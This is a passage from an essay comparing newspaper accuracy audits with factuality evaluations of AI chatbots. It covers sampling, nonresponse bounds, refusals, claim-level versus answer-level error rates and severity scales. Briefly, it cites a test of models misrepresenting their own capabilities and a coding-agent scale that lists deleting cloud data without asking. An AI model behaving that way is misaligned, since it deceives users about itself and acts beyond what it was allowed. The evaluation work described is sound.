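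The formula can't correct the San Jose figures, because calculating a news source's sensitivity requires a set of stories whose errors are already known. Tillinghast had no such set, only two interested parties and nobody to decide between them.

### Settling disputes and publishing the rest

Evaluators can avoid that deadlock by choosing a judge for each claim rather than for the whole answer. For the answer about Ellerby Bridge, the county engineer Ana Ruiz is the best judge of her own quotation, at least if the press release confirms her memory. Evaluators should check the bridge's opening date against the archive. Neither Ruiz nor the archive can show whether leaving out the lorry ban misleads the user, so two outside graders who know what the user wanted should judge that.

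The outside graders should work separately and write down their verdicts before they see each other's, or any defence of the answer by the model or its developer. When a model's answer contradicts a reference answer, they can follow the rule in *PHYRD* (2026), a test based on theoretical physics research. Its graders check both the model's answer and the reference solution against the question, and look for faults in the test materials before they mark the model wrong. They then apply the same decision to every model. In one problem, the question could refer to either of two kinds of derivative, so they accepted either from any model that stated its choice and used it consistently.

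The developer should have a chance to reply to alleged errors, as the San Jose reporters did. An admission can settle the matter. If the developer denies the error, a third judge should decide on the evidence, however firmly the developer's reply or the model's answer is worded. The third judge should also review a random sample of the claims that both original judges passed. Otherwise the review can only remove errors from the count, as it did in the physics tests.

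Some disputes will remain, and *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a good way to handle them. The researchers used four AI models to find suspicious labels in tests of fact-checking systems, and five of the researchers then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. They corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous cases into a separate collection called GrayFacts. Developers can still study those cases, but they no longer count as simply right or wrong.

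The published results should show how much depended on these decisions. Suppose two graders check 1,000 claims. They agree that 60 are wrong and disagree about another 50. The third grader finds that 20 of the 50 are errors and 15 are not, and can't decide on the last 15. The error rate is 8 percent if the undecided claims are all correct and 9.5 percent if they are all wrong. The report should give both figures, along with the 50 disagreements and each grader's verdicts. A reader who thinks the third grader was too lenient can then count all 50 as errors and get 11 percent.

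## Choosing what to check and handling missing judgments

Unlike claims that remain undecided after a third review, many newspaper stories were never judged, because researchers left them out of the sample or nobody returned the questionnaire. AI evaluations also leave out some answers and fail to get judgments on others. These gaps can change an error rate by more than the usual difference between two models.

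### What the newspaper audits left out

The American, Swiss and Italian audits all excluded wire agency stories, which probably raised their error rates. Baerns found that German agency reports were 90 percent accurate. If that figure were comparable with the audit figures, a newspaper that took half its stories from agencies would have errors in about 30 percent of its stories instead of 50 percent. The figures may not be comparable, because the people named in the agency reports might have found more to object to.

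Porlezza and colleagues also included only articles signed with a name or initials. Unsigned items tend to be short, and sources find fewer errors in short items. Tillinghast reports that sources in San Jose found errors in 40 percent of stories under 10 inches long and 63 percent of those over 20 inches. Including unsigned items would therefore probably have lowered the measured error rate, though not always because they are more accurate. Some are press releases with a few words changed, and whoever wrote the release is unlikely to spot a mistake in it.

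Researchers cannot reach any source for some stories, such as a report on a fatal crash with no surviving witnesses. The sources they can reach are more likely to have an office and a published address. Government officials made up 36.7 percent of the sources in the American audit. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear. San Jose sources found errors in 58 percent of local government stories but only 40 percent of police and court stories, so a sample with many officials could make a newspaper look less accurate than it is. But officials often know the reporters who cover them, and this familiarity tends to make sources more lenient.

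Experts also made up a larger share of the Swiss sources (24.5 percent) than of the American ones (11.6 percent). If experts are stricter about facts, this could explain part of the higher Swiss error rate.

Asking only one person per story lowers the measured rate, because a second judge can add errors to the list but can't remove any. Suppose two sources each find an objective error in 48 percent of stories. If their findings were unrelated, at least one of them would find an error in 73 percent:

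$$1-(1-0.48)^2 = 0.73$$

Two people will often notice the same misspelled name, so the real figure would be lower. Some of the additional complaints would also be mistaken.

### Questionnaires that never came back

American sources judged 68.5 percent of the stories that researchers sent out and found an error of some kind in 61 percent of those. Nobody knows what they would have found in the rest. But the rate for the whole sample must lie between two extremes, one where every unjudged story was free of errors and one where every unjudged story had at least one. If $r$ is the response rate and $e$ is the error rate among the stories judged, then

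$$\text{lowest} = r\,e \qquad\qquad \text{highest} = r\,e + (1-r)$$

For the American audit, the lowest possible rate is 0.685 × 0.61, or 42 percent. Adding the 31.5 percent of stories that nobody judged gives the highest possible rate, 73 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other audits.

| Audit | Kind of error | Stories judged | Error rate among those | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
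| Minneapolis (Charnley) | Any | 591 of 1,000 | 46% | 27% | 68% |
| San Jose (Tillinghast) | Any | 270 of 496 | 47% | 26% | 71% |
| 14 US dailies | Any | 3,287 of 4,800 | 61% | 42% | 73% |
| 14 US dailies | Objective | 3,287 of 4,800 | 48.2% | 33% | 65% |
| Switzerland | Objective | 504 of 1,000 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Italy | Objective | 154 of 1,000 | 51.9% | 8% | 93% |

The gap between the lowest and highest possible error rates equals the share of stories that nobody judged. Sending out more stories narrows the gap only if a larger share of sources reply.

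These limits are very cautious, since it is hard to believe that all 1,513 unjudged American stories were free of errors. If between 40 and 70 percent of them had errors, the rate for the whole sample would be between 54 and 64 percent. The 61 percent figure is therefore probably close to the true rate.

The comparison between Switzerland and the United States is less certain. Assuming the unjudged American stories had objective errors as often as the judged ones, the Swiss and American rates would be equal if 36 percent of the unjudged Swiss stories had objective errors, compared with 60 percent of the judged ones. The difference could be that large if sources with a complaint were much more willing to reply. But sources pleased with a story may also have been more willing to reply, so the bias could go either way.

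The American researchers could have compared early replies with those that came only after reminders. If the late replies listed fewer errors, the stories that nobody judged probably had fewer still.

In Italy, even the moderate assumption that 40 to 70 percent of the unjudged stories had errors puts the overall share of stories with errors between 42 and 67 percent. That range depends mostly on the assumption, because the replies cover less than a sixth of the sample. This is why Porlezza and colleagues call the Italian results exploratory. The usual margin of error, about eight points for 154 replies, doesn't account for the missing replies and would make the result look far more certain than it is.

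The replies were also unevenly spread. The Sicilian paper had a 5 percent response rate, or about 10 judged stories out of 200, and the final sample had no other southern paper. The Italian figure therefore reveals very little about southern newspapers. Porlezza and colleagues suggest that some Italians didn't reply because they doubted that the study would change anything. Those people might well have had a low opinion of their newspaper's accuracy.

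### Choosing prompts for an AI evaluation

Testers outside an AI company have to choose their own prompts because they can't collect all the answers a chatbot gives its users, whereas a newspaper auditor can buy every issue. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question may also get different answers. Outside testers can try to imitate ordinary use, look for hard cases, or ask experts what matters. AI companies can also use real conversations, including those that users complained about.

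The choice of what to check can greatly change the result. In one safety test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI used difficult prompts based on cases that existing models had handled badly, and 17.8 percent of the answers to the harassment prompts broke its rules. In another, OpenAI took broadly typical ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.5 write a new one. It estimated that 0.056 percent of the new replies would break the harassment rules. The first rate is about 300 times the second. These tests were about harmful content, but choosing hard prompts can inflate a factual error rate in the same way.

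Typical conversations have drawbacks too. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5 had to continue conversations in which GPT-5.4 had written the earlier replies. A random sample will also contain very little about any one subject. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), only about 0.51 percent of US conversations on Claude's consumer app are about elections or voting. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them, and getting all five wrong would raise the model's overall error rate by only half a percentage point. A tester who cares about voting should therefore add more voting questions and report their error rate separately, but still give them a combined weight of only 0.51 percent in the overall rate.

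Flagged conversations have the opposite problem, because every one led to a complaint. OpenAI's results on them can show whether a new model makes fewer mistakes than an old one in similar conversations, but not how often users encounter errors, because the set leaves out conversations that nobody flagged, including those with mistakes the user didn't notice.

Choosing prompts that an earlier model failed also makes its successor look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 100 hard ones it is wrong half the time, and on the other 900 it is wrong 5 percent of the time. A tester collects all the questions that it got wrong and asks the same model again:

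| Questions | Number | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |
| The questions it got wrong, original answers | 95 | 95 | 100% |
| The same questions, asked again | 95 | 27 | 29% |

The error rate falls from 100 to 29 percent although the model hasn't changed. Some of its original errors were bad luck, and it doesn't repeat them all. A new model of the same quality would show the same false improvement if the tester compared its answers with the old model's original ones. The tester should therefore run both models again.

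Running both models again doesn't help with errors that a model makes every time. Suppose the old model always gets 40 questions about Danish tax wrong, and the new one always gets 40 questions about Norwegian tax wrong. Neither is more accurate, but a test made from complaints about the old model would contain only the Danish questions, so it would favor the new model. Comparing two models released after the complaints is fairer, although a model closely related to the old one may share its weaknesses.

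SimpleQA Verified has a related bias. It excludes the questions that three leading models all got right, which removed more correct answers from those models' results than from the results of any model that would have missed some of those questions.

Experts can find important questions that would seldom turn up in a random sample. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models on voting in ten US states. They consulted current and former election officials to make sure their questions were ones voters really have. One question was about what happens in Arizona when officials can't verify the signature on a ballot. The six models answered in English and Spanish, and seven of the 12 answers were outdated or wrong. Most of the models gave five business days as the time limit for fixing the problem, but the limit for the 2026 elections was five calendar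 days. Few people will ask about this, but someone who relies on the old deadline could lose their vote.

Across the ten states, 12 percent of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16 percent were incomplete or unclear. De la Fuente and her co-authors warn against treating these as national rates, because they chose states partly for recent rule changes and lawsuits. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7 percent in Georgia to 28 percent in Ohio.

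### What a voting test samples

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran a much larger test before the November 2026 US midterms. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* covers 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features in Google Search. The researchers took their questions about 63 close races word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

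In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was outdated or wrong, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1 percent of answers had a clear factual error. Autocomplete is a good guide to what people type into search engines, but they may ask chatbots longer questions with more detail about their own situation.

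Anthropic questioned whether the test had measured the product that voters use. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), the company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). An API lets software send prompts to a model without going through the consumer app, which may have its own instructions and filters. The right way to answer this objection is to test the web interface too, and the nonprofit said it had done so and obtained comparable results.

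Meta had made a similar complaint in 2024. It told Quartz that an election study had "analyzed the wrong Meta product" by testing Llama 2, a model for developers.

The distinction matters, but testing through the developer interface (API) doesn't necessarily make a chatbot look worse. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues gave identical prompts to seven chatbots through their consumer interfaces and to the closest matching models through the API. Averaged over nine tests, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On one test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4 to 87.3 percent) but slightly lower in the consumer app (88.3 to 89.0 percent). The companies don't disclose exactly which model versions their apps use, so part of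 the difference may come from the models rather than the interface.

The ranking of the seven systems was almost the same either way on AA-Omniscience, the only broad knowledge quiz with short written answers among the nine tests. The systems' scores on it were far apart, while rankings changed most on tests where scores were close.

A tester also can't measure the gap once and subtract it from later results. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compares health answers from the API, ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health. The largest differences were in readability, formatting and attempts to engage the user, and some of these reversed when the underlying model changed.

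Web access makes comparisons harder still. Wang and colleagues turned off web search where they could and told Gemini not to use it, so their 3.4 points don't include differences in how the products search. In the ten-state study, de la Fuente and colleagues turned search on, but the models didn't always seem to use it. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. For each answer, a tester therefore needs to record whether the model searched, as well as whether it could have. De la Fuente and colleagues also used the API for five of the six models but typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand, so they caution against comparing Meta's results directly with the others'.

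The right way to test depends on who will use the result. For voters who ask the Claude app, the test should run in the app with its normal search settings. If a county is building a voter help line on the API, the test should use the API and include the county's own instructions.

### Refusals, failures and claims that nobody can check

Some questions get no answer that can be graded. According to Gardner, 32 percent of the answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

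These cases resemble unreturned questionnaires, but the comparison works poorly for refusals. A newspaper story that nobody judged is still in print, along with any mistakes in it, whereas a chatbot that says it doesn't know has told the user nothing false. A product can therefore give fewer false answers by answering fewer questions. If 10 percent of the answers given were wrong in both languages, 8.6 percent of the English questions would lead to a wrong answer but only 6.8 percent of the Spanish ones, so the Spanish version would look safer because it answered a smaller share of questions.

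A technical failure is different, because the user may try again and get a wrong answer. The closest match to an unreturned questionnaire is an answer that the user has read but the grader can't check. The only evidence may be on a county website that is offline, or a claim such as "many polling places open early" may be too vague to test.

Ungradable answers are rare in tests with short or multiple-choice answers. Wang and colleagues could extract a result from 99.9 percent of theirs. The problem is bigger in long answers, where a claim may be true even though the grader finds no evidence for it. FActScore and SAFE give such claims no credit, as if they were wrong. Leaving these claims out of the score instead amounts to assuming that they are wrong as often as the claims the grader could check.

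Suppose a tester asks an invented chatbot 1,000 voting questions. It declines 120, and another 40 fail for technical reasons. Of the 840 answers, the grader can't check 60. It marks 78 of the other 780 wrong, or 10 percent. The possible range around that figure depends on what the tester wants to know:

| What the tester wants to know | Out of | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often are the chatbot's answers wrong? | 840 answers | 9.3% | 16.4% |
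| How often would a question lead to a wrong answer if users retried after technical failures? | 1,000 questions | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| How often would the chatbot be wrong if it had to answer every question? | 1,000 questions | 7.8% | 29.8% |

The first row allows for all 60 unchecked answers being wrong. The second adds the 40 technical failures, and the third adds the 120 refusals. Suppose a rival chatbot answered all 1,000 questions and got 12 percent wrong, with every answer checked. Its error rate would seem worse than the first chatbot's 10 percent, but it could be better on any of the three measures.

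The tester can narrow the range by making an extra effort to check a random sample of the missing cases. Suppose she picks 20 of the 60 unchecked answers at random, calls the county election offices, and learns that five are wrong. If the same share of all 60 is wrong, the chatbot has made 93 errors in 840 answers, a rate of 11.1 percent. With only 20 calls, the true share of wrong answers among the 60 could be from about 10 to 50 percent, but the overall error rate would be about 10 to 13 percent, compared with 9.3 to 16.4 percent without the calls.

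Newspaper researchers could do the same with unreturned questionnaires. If Maier and Meyer had phoned a random sample of 100 of the 1,513 sources who never replied, and all 100 had answered, the 31-point range in the American audit would have shrunk to about six points.

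## Counting errors by claim, by answer and by severity

The choice of error rate can change which newspaper or model looks worse. Sources found 1.52 errors per story in Berry's Bay Area audit, compared with 1.17 in Blankenburg's audit of two other West Coast papers. But they found errors in only 54 percent of the stories in Berry's audit, compared with 60 percent in Blankenburg's. Although the six-point gap could be chance with samples this small, Berry's papers look clearly worse by errors per story and no worse by the share of stories with errors.

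### What each rate measures

The number of errors per story shows how many corrections an editor would have to print. The share of stories with an error is the chance that a reader of one story will come across a mistake. The claim-level error rate is the chance that a single statement is wrong.

San Jose sources marked 0.91 errors per story, and 47 percent of stories had at least one, so each faulty story had nearly two on average. Nobody counted the correct statements, so the share of claims that were wrong is unknown. If the average story contained 30 claims, about 3 percent of them would be wrong. The same newspaper could therefore have errors in 47 percent of its stories and 3 percent of its claims, and the second figure makes it sound much more reliable.

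The share of faulty stories is also a poor way to compare very inaccurate reporting. Tillinghast cites earlier studies in which sources found between 2.16 and 6.2 errors per story in science and other specialist news, and only 9 to 31 percent of stories had none. A science desk could cut its errors from six per story to three and still have a mistake in most of its stories. The same problem can arise when measuring the share of long AI answers that contain an error.

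### How length changes the rate

Suppose every claim in an answer has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and an error in one claim doesn't affect the others. Each claim is right with probability $1-p$, so all *n* claims are right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the answer contains at least one error is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table shows some examples.

| Claims that are wrong | Claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer | Answers with an error |
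|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 | 0.4 | 33.5% |
| 2% | 10 | 0.2 | 18.3% |
| 2% | 20 | 0.4 | 33.2% |
| 1% | 40 | 0.4 | 33.1% |

Halving the claim-level error rate almost halves the share of faulty answers, but only if the answers stay the same length. If they also double in length, the share hardly changes. When *p* is small, this share depends almost entirely on *np*, the average number of wrong claims per answer.

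Length may explain why San Jose sources found errors in 40 percent of stories under 10 inches and 63 percent of those over 20. By the formula, doubling the length of a story with a 40 percent chance of error raises the chance to 64 percent:

$$1-(1-0.40)^2 = 0.64$$

The long stories were more than twice the length of the short ones, so they should have done worse than 64 percent if they had as many errors per inch. They were probably at least as accurate per inch. But a source may know about only part of a long story, so more of its errors could have gone unnoticed.

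An editor could therefore improve a newspaper's score just by printing shorter stories, and an AI company could improve its model's score by training it to give shorter answers.

### OpenAI's rates from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.5 is an example of more accurate claims in longer answers. OpenAI reported a 23 percent improvement in its claims but only a 3 percent drop in faulty answers. If the first figure means that the claim-level error rate fell by 23 percent, the formula implies that GPT-5.5 made about a quarter more claims per answer. Users would then have got at least a quarter more correct claims per answer and slightly fewer wrong ones. This helps users who wanted the extra information, but not those who needed only one fact.

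OpenAI adjusts for length in its health tests, where long answers have more chances to earn points. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,863 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 48.0 to 39.6. Long answers also have more chances to contain a mistake, but OpenAI describes no such adjustment for its hallucination rates.

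The simplest solution is to publish the number of claims. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 in the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column below applies the formula to the chart's figures, treating every answer as average in length.

| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per answer | Answers with a major error | Answers with any error, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
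| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 4.8% | 29% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 11.6% | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 22.0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 20.6% | 66% |

OpenAI counted only answers with a "major" error, which probably explains much of the gap between the last two columns. The order of the older models o3 and GPT-4o depends on which rate is used. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims were wrong, but it made about one more claim per answer, and more of its answers had a major error. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

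Press reports gave GPT-5.2 Thinking error rates of 0.8 percent of claims and 5.8 percent of answers. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines the two rates as the share of claims with a factual error and the share of answers with at least one major error, but shows the overall values only in charts. Its text reports a hallucination rate below 1 percent in each of five fields, including law and finance, when the model could browse the web, which is consistent with a claim-level rate of 0.8 percent. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that answers with errors were 30 percent less common than with GPT-5.1. The press figures imply a drop of 34 percent, from 8.8 percent for GPT-5.1 to 5.8 percent. The reported figures are therefore plausible, though OpenAI's text doesn't confirm them exactly.

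The same press reports gave GPT-5 Thinking error rates of 1.1 percent by claim and 7.3 percent by answer, compared with 4.5 and 4.8 percent in the earlier chart. It seems unlikely that the model alone caused the claim rate to fall by three quarters while the answer rate rose by half. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the way it divided answers into claims. An answer with one mistake has a claim-level error rate of 10 percent if the grader divides it into ten claims, but 5 percent if the grader divides it into twenty.

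OpenAI has since changed what it reports several times:

| Model and date | Prompts | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | ChatGPT traffic | Yes | Major errors |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Typical ChatGPT conversations | Yes | Major errors |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Conversations users flagged | Yes | Any error |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Conversations users flagged | No | Any error |
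| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Three difficult sets, one of them flagged | Yes | Any error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations users flagged | No | Any error |

In July 2026, OpenAI replaced the claim-level rate with a measure of how often a model repeats the specific error that a user flagged. The new measure depends less on answer length, because a longer answer doesn't add more flagged errors to repeat, but it doesn't count new mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so many of the answers that avoided the flagged error must have contained another one.

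OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update, again reports both rates. OpenAI tested the models on conversations full of factual claims, on flagged conversations, and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were over 60 percent lower on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30 percent lower on the other two sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again omits the claim-level rate. It says Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but without claim counts, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from shorter answers.

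The 4.2 percent hallucination rate that Forlini tracked for GPT-6 Astra probably doesn't measure factual error about the world. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the figure among its alignment results, alongside 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, and the two percentages differ by nearly that factor. If the percentages come from that test, they show how often the models were wrong about what they could do, and can't be compared with rates of factual error.

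### Errors that come in groups

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and we can test this assumption with newspaper data. If a story has many claims and each has a small chance of being wrong, the share of stories with at least one error should be about $1-e^{-m}$, where *m* is the average number of errors per story. In the largest American audit, *m* was 1.36, so about 74 percent of stories should have had an error, but sources found errors in 61 percent.

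The same calculation works for every audit in the table that Stray reproduces.

| Audit | Errors per story | Expected share with an error | Actual share | Errors per faulty story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley | 0.77 | 54% | 46% | 1.7 |
| Brown | 0.86 | 58% | 41% | 2.1 |
| Berry | 1.52 | 78% | 54% | 2.8 |
| Blankenburg | 1.17 | 69% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Marshall | 1.12 | 67% | 52% | 2.2 |
| Tillinghast | 0.91 | 60% | 47% | 1.9 |
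| Maier, Raleigh | 1.13 | 68% | 55% | 2.1 |
| Maier and Meyer | 1.36 | 74% | 61% | 2.2 |

The actual share of stories with errors is lower than expected in all eight, by 8 to 24 percentage points. Errors therefore cluster, so more stories are error-free than chance would produce, and the faulty ones contain more errors.

Some clustering is inevitable because long stories have more room for errors, but length doesn't seem to be the main cause. If errors in San Jose had been spread randomly among stories of similar length, the shares of stories with errors would correspond to an average of at most about 0.66 errors per story, but sources marked an average of 0.91. A reporter who misunderstands a subject is likely to get several things wrong. The sources may also account for some of the clustering, since a strict source marks more errors and one bad quotation can lead to two complaints.

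AI errors probably cluster too. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it may get the birthplace, employer and publications wrong in one answer. When every answer has *n* claims, the answer-level rate can be as low as *p* if the wrong claims are all in answers that are entirely wrong, and as high as *np* if no answer has more than one wrong claim. With 20 claims per answer and 2 percent of them wrong, between 2 and 40 percent of answers could have an error. The formula's 33 percent is a guess within that range, so testers should count the faulty answers directly.

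Clustering also makes a claim-level rate less certain than the number of claims suggests. Suppose a tester checks 19,000 claims in 950 answers, 20 in each. If errors in the same answer have a correlation of 0.1, the claims provide only as much information as about 6,550 independent ones:

$$\frac{19{,}000}{1+(20-1)\times 0.1} \approx 6{,}550$$

The margin of error is then about 70 percent wider than a calculation from 19,000 separate claims would give.

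Clustering is useful to readers, though, because someone who finds one wrong date in a story or an AI answer has good reason to check the rest.

### Two out of every ten stories

These rates are easy to confuse, and Tillinghast confused them in his own paper. San Jose reporters accepted about a fifth of the errors that sources claimed to find. Tillinghast treated that share of claimed errors as a share of stories, concluding that "even reporters admit" a reader will find mistakes in two out of every ten stories.

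But the fifth was a share of alleged errors, not of stories. Reporters accepted 22 percent of 200 claims, or about 44. Even if each accepted error was in a different story, only 44 of the 270 stories, or 16 percent, contained one. If some stories had two or more, the share was lower. The mistake is hard to notice because 20 percent and 16 percent are both believable. If sources had made 600 claims about the same stories and reporters had accepted a fifth of them, Tillinghast's reasoning would still have given two stories in ten, although up to 120 stories, or 44 percent, could have contained an accepted error.

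If the press figures are right, 5.8 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers with web access had a major error, but only 0.8 percent of its claims were wrong. Samaa TV reported the 5.8 percent as the model's average hallucination rate. Readers could easily make a similar mistake here by taking that figure as the share of the model's statements that are false, which would be about seven times too high.

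### Counting the questions a model doesn't answer

Abstentions create another choice of denominator. OpenAI reported that one version of GPT-5 answered 46 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly and hallucinated on 49 percent. That leaves about 5 percent on which it abstained. The same wrong answers can produce three rates:

| Wrong answers divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| All questions | 49% |
| Questions the model attempted | 52% |
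| Questions it didn't answer correctly | 91% |

OpenAI used the first denominator. Artificial Analysis uses the last one for its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, so that rate can rise when a model learns more. For example, it can rise if an old model abstains on 30 of 100 questions and a new one answers 20 of those correctly but is otherwise the same.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Correct minus wrong |
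|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 30 |
| New model | 70 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 50 |

The new model gives no more wrong answers than the old one, but its hallucination rate is much higher because the rate divides wrong answers by total failures, and the new model has fewer failures.

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience when it came out, and a hallucination rate of 86 percent. That rate is the share of the questions it didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. If it answered 60 percent of all the questions correctly, it was wrong on about 34 percent of them (0.86 × 0.40), not 86 percent. This is still a lot. With the same accuracy and a hallucination rate of 20 percent, it would have been wrong on only 8 percent.

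Newer models still differ widely in how often they hallucinate. Scores on the revised quiz imply a rate of about 69 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 12 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

For someone choosing a chatbot, the shares of all questions it gets right and wrong are more useful than its hallucination rate. That rate is better for developers who want to know whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly.

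### How serious the errors are

All of these rates count a misspelled street name the same as a wrong dose of medicine. Severity ratings avoid this, but an average rating can hide how many errors were serious. The American average of 2.8 out of 7 could mean that sources rated nearly every error a 3, or that they rated 70 percent of errors a 1 and 30 percent a 7, the most serious rating. An evaluation should therefore report how many errors received each rating.

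The average severity of each type of error can also mislead, because it doesn't reflect how often that error occurs. In the data from Porlezza and colleagues, sources in both countries rated wrong names worse than misquotations, but misquotations were far more common. Multiplying the share of American stories with each type of error by its average severity gives 84 points per 100 stories for missing information, 63 for misquotations and about 11 for wrong names. An editor who wanted to reduce the total harm would start with missing information, even though a wrong name is worse for the person misnamed. These totals are rough, because an error rated 6 may not be exactly twice as bad as one rated 3.

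Severity and frequency may also go together. Porlezza and colleagues found that the Swiss newspapers with fewer objective errors tended to have milder ones. Sources marked fewer mistakes in *Südostschweiz* than in the *Tages-Anzeiger*, and considered them less severe. The study covered only five newspapers, so this could easily be a coincidence.

AI testers mostly use shorter scales:

| Used for | Levels | Highest level | Who rates |
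|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper audits | 1 to 7 | "Major error" | News source |
| EBU and BBC audit | None, some, significant | Could materially mislead the reader | Journalist |
| GPT-5.2's factual errors | Major or not | No definition in the system card's text | AI model |
| GPT-5.6's misbehaviour as a coding agent | 0 to 4 | Part of a broader misaligned plan | AI model |

The EBU's definition is better than the label "major" with no definition, because two journalists can discuss whether an error would mislead a reader. Counting only significant issues also changes the results considerably, since 81 percent of answers had some issue but only 45 percent had a significant one.

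The coding-agent scale doesn't cover factual errors, but OpenAI defines its levels clearly. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, and OpenAI gives examples such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. A scale for factual errors could define its levels by their effects in the same way:

- **Minor:** correcting the error wouldn't change what the user does or concludes.
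- **Major:** correcting it would change the user's decision or the answer to their question.
- **Critical:** acting on it could seriously damage the user's health, finances or legal rights.

On this scale, getting Ellerby Bridge's opening year wrong by two years is a minor error for a commuter, while leaving out the lorry ban is a major one for a lorry driver. The same mistake can be more serious for one user than for another. Newspaper audits had a similar problem, because news sources rated how serious an error was to them rather than to readers.

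### A minimum set of figures

A factuality evaluation of long answers should publish at least the following:

1. the number of questions, and how many the model declined
2. the number of answers and claims checked, with the average number of claims per answer
3. the claim-level error rate
4. the share of answers with any error, and the share with a major or critical one
5. the definitions of a claim and of each severity level.

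Developers should give these figures as actual numbers as well as percentage changes from an older model. The GPT-5 chart showed three of them side by side, so this is a reasonable request. The table shows how the figures might look for two invented assistants.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Declined | 50 | 200 |
| Answers checked | 950 | 800 |
| Claims checked | 19,000 (20 per answer) | 8,000 (10 per answer) |
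| Wrong claims | 380 (2%) | 240 (3%) |
| Answers with any error | 247 (26%) | 176 (22%) |
| Answers with a major or critical error | 38 (4%) | 48 (6%) |

A's developer could advertise its lower error rate per claim, and B's could advertise its smaller share of faulty answers. Users who see the whole table can choose based on their own needs. A publisher who has to correct every faulty answer before printing it would have less work per answer with B. Someone asking about a tenancy dispute would probably be better off with A, because it answers more questions and makes fewer mistakes that could change what they do.

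## What complaints and corrections miss

Newspapers and AI companies also learn about their mistakes without paying for an audit, because readers write in and users flag bad answers. To test how complete this record is, Scott Maier checked whether newspapers had corrected the errors that news sources found in his audit with Philip Meyer. He found corrections for about one faulty story in fifty.

### Maier's corrections study

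Maier used ten of the audited dailies, including the *Charlotte Observer*, the *Miami Herald* and the *Wichita Eagle*. According to Slate, he sampled 3,600 stories, 400 from each of eight papers and 200 each from the *Detroit Free Press* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. About 69 percent of the sources replied. They marked 2,615 objective errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of the stories they judged. Maier left out subjective errors because they are easier to dispute.

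The newspapers had corrected 23 of the 1,220 stories, or 1.9 percent. No paper corrected more than 4.2 percent of its faulty stories.

| What happened | Stories | Share of faulty stories |
|---|---|---|
| The source found an objective error | 1,220 | 100% |
| The source told the newspaper | 130 | 10.7% |
| The source told the newspaper, which printed a correction | 4 | 0.3% |
| The newspaper printed a correction without hearing from the source | 19 | 1.6% |

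Complaining to the newspaper made little difference to whether a story was corrected. Newspapers corrected 3.1 percent of the stories that sources had complained about and 1.7 percent of the others, and with so few corrections the difference could be due to chance. In most of the corrected stories, someone other than the main source must have spotted the error, perhaps the reporter or another person in the story.

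It isn't clear whether the 130 sources asked for corrections. Slate reports that they did, but Maier, writing in Nieman Reports, says only that they informed the newspaper. An editor might not treat a friendly remark about a wrong age as a request for a correction.

Maier's title for the study described corrections as two percent of factual errors, but the two percent is a share of stories. The average faulty story had more than two errors, so if each correction fixed one error, the newspapers corrected 0.9 percent of the errors.

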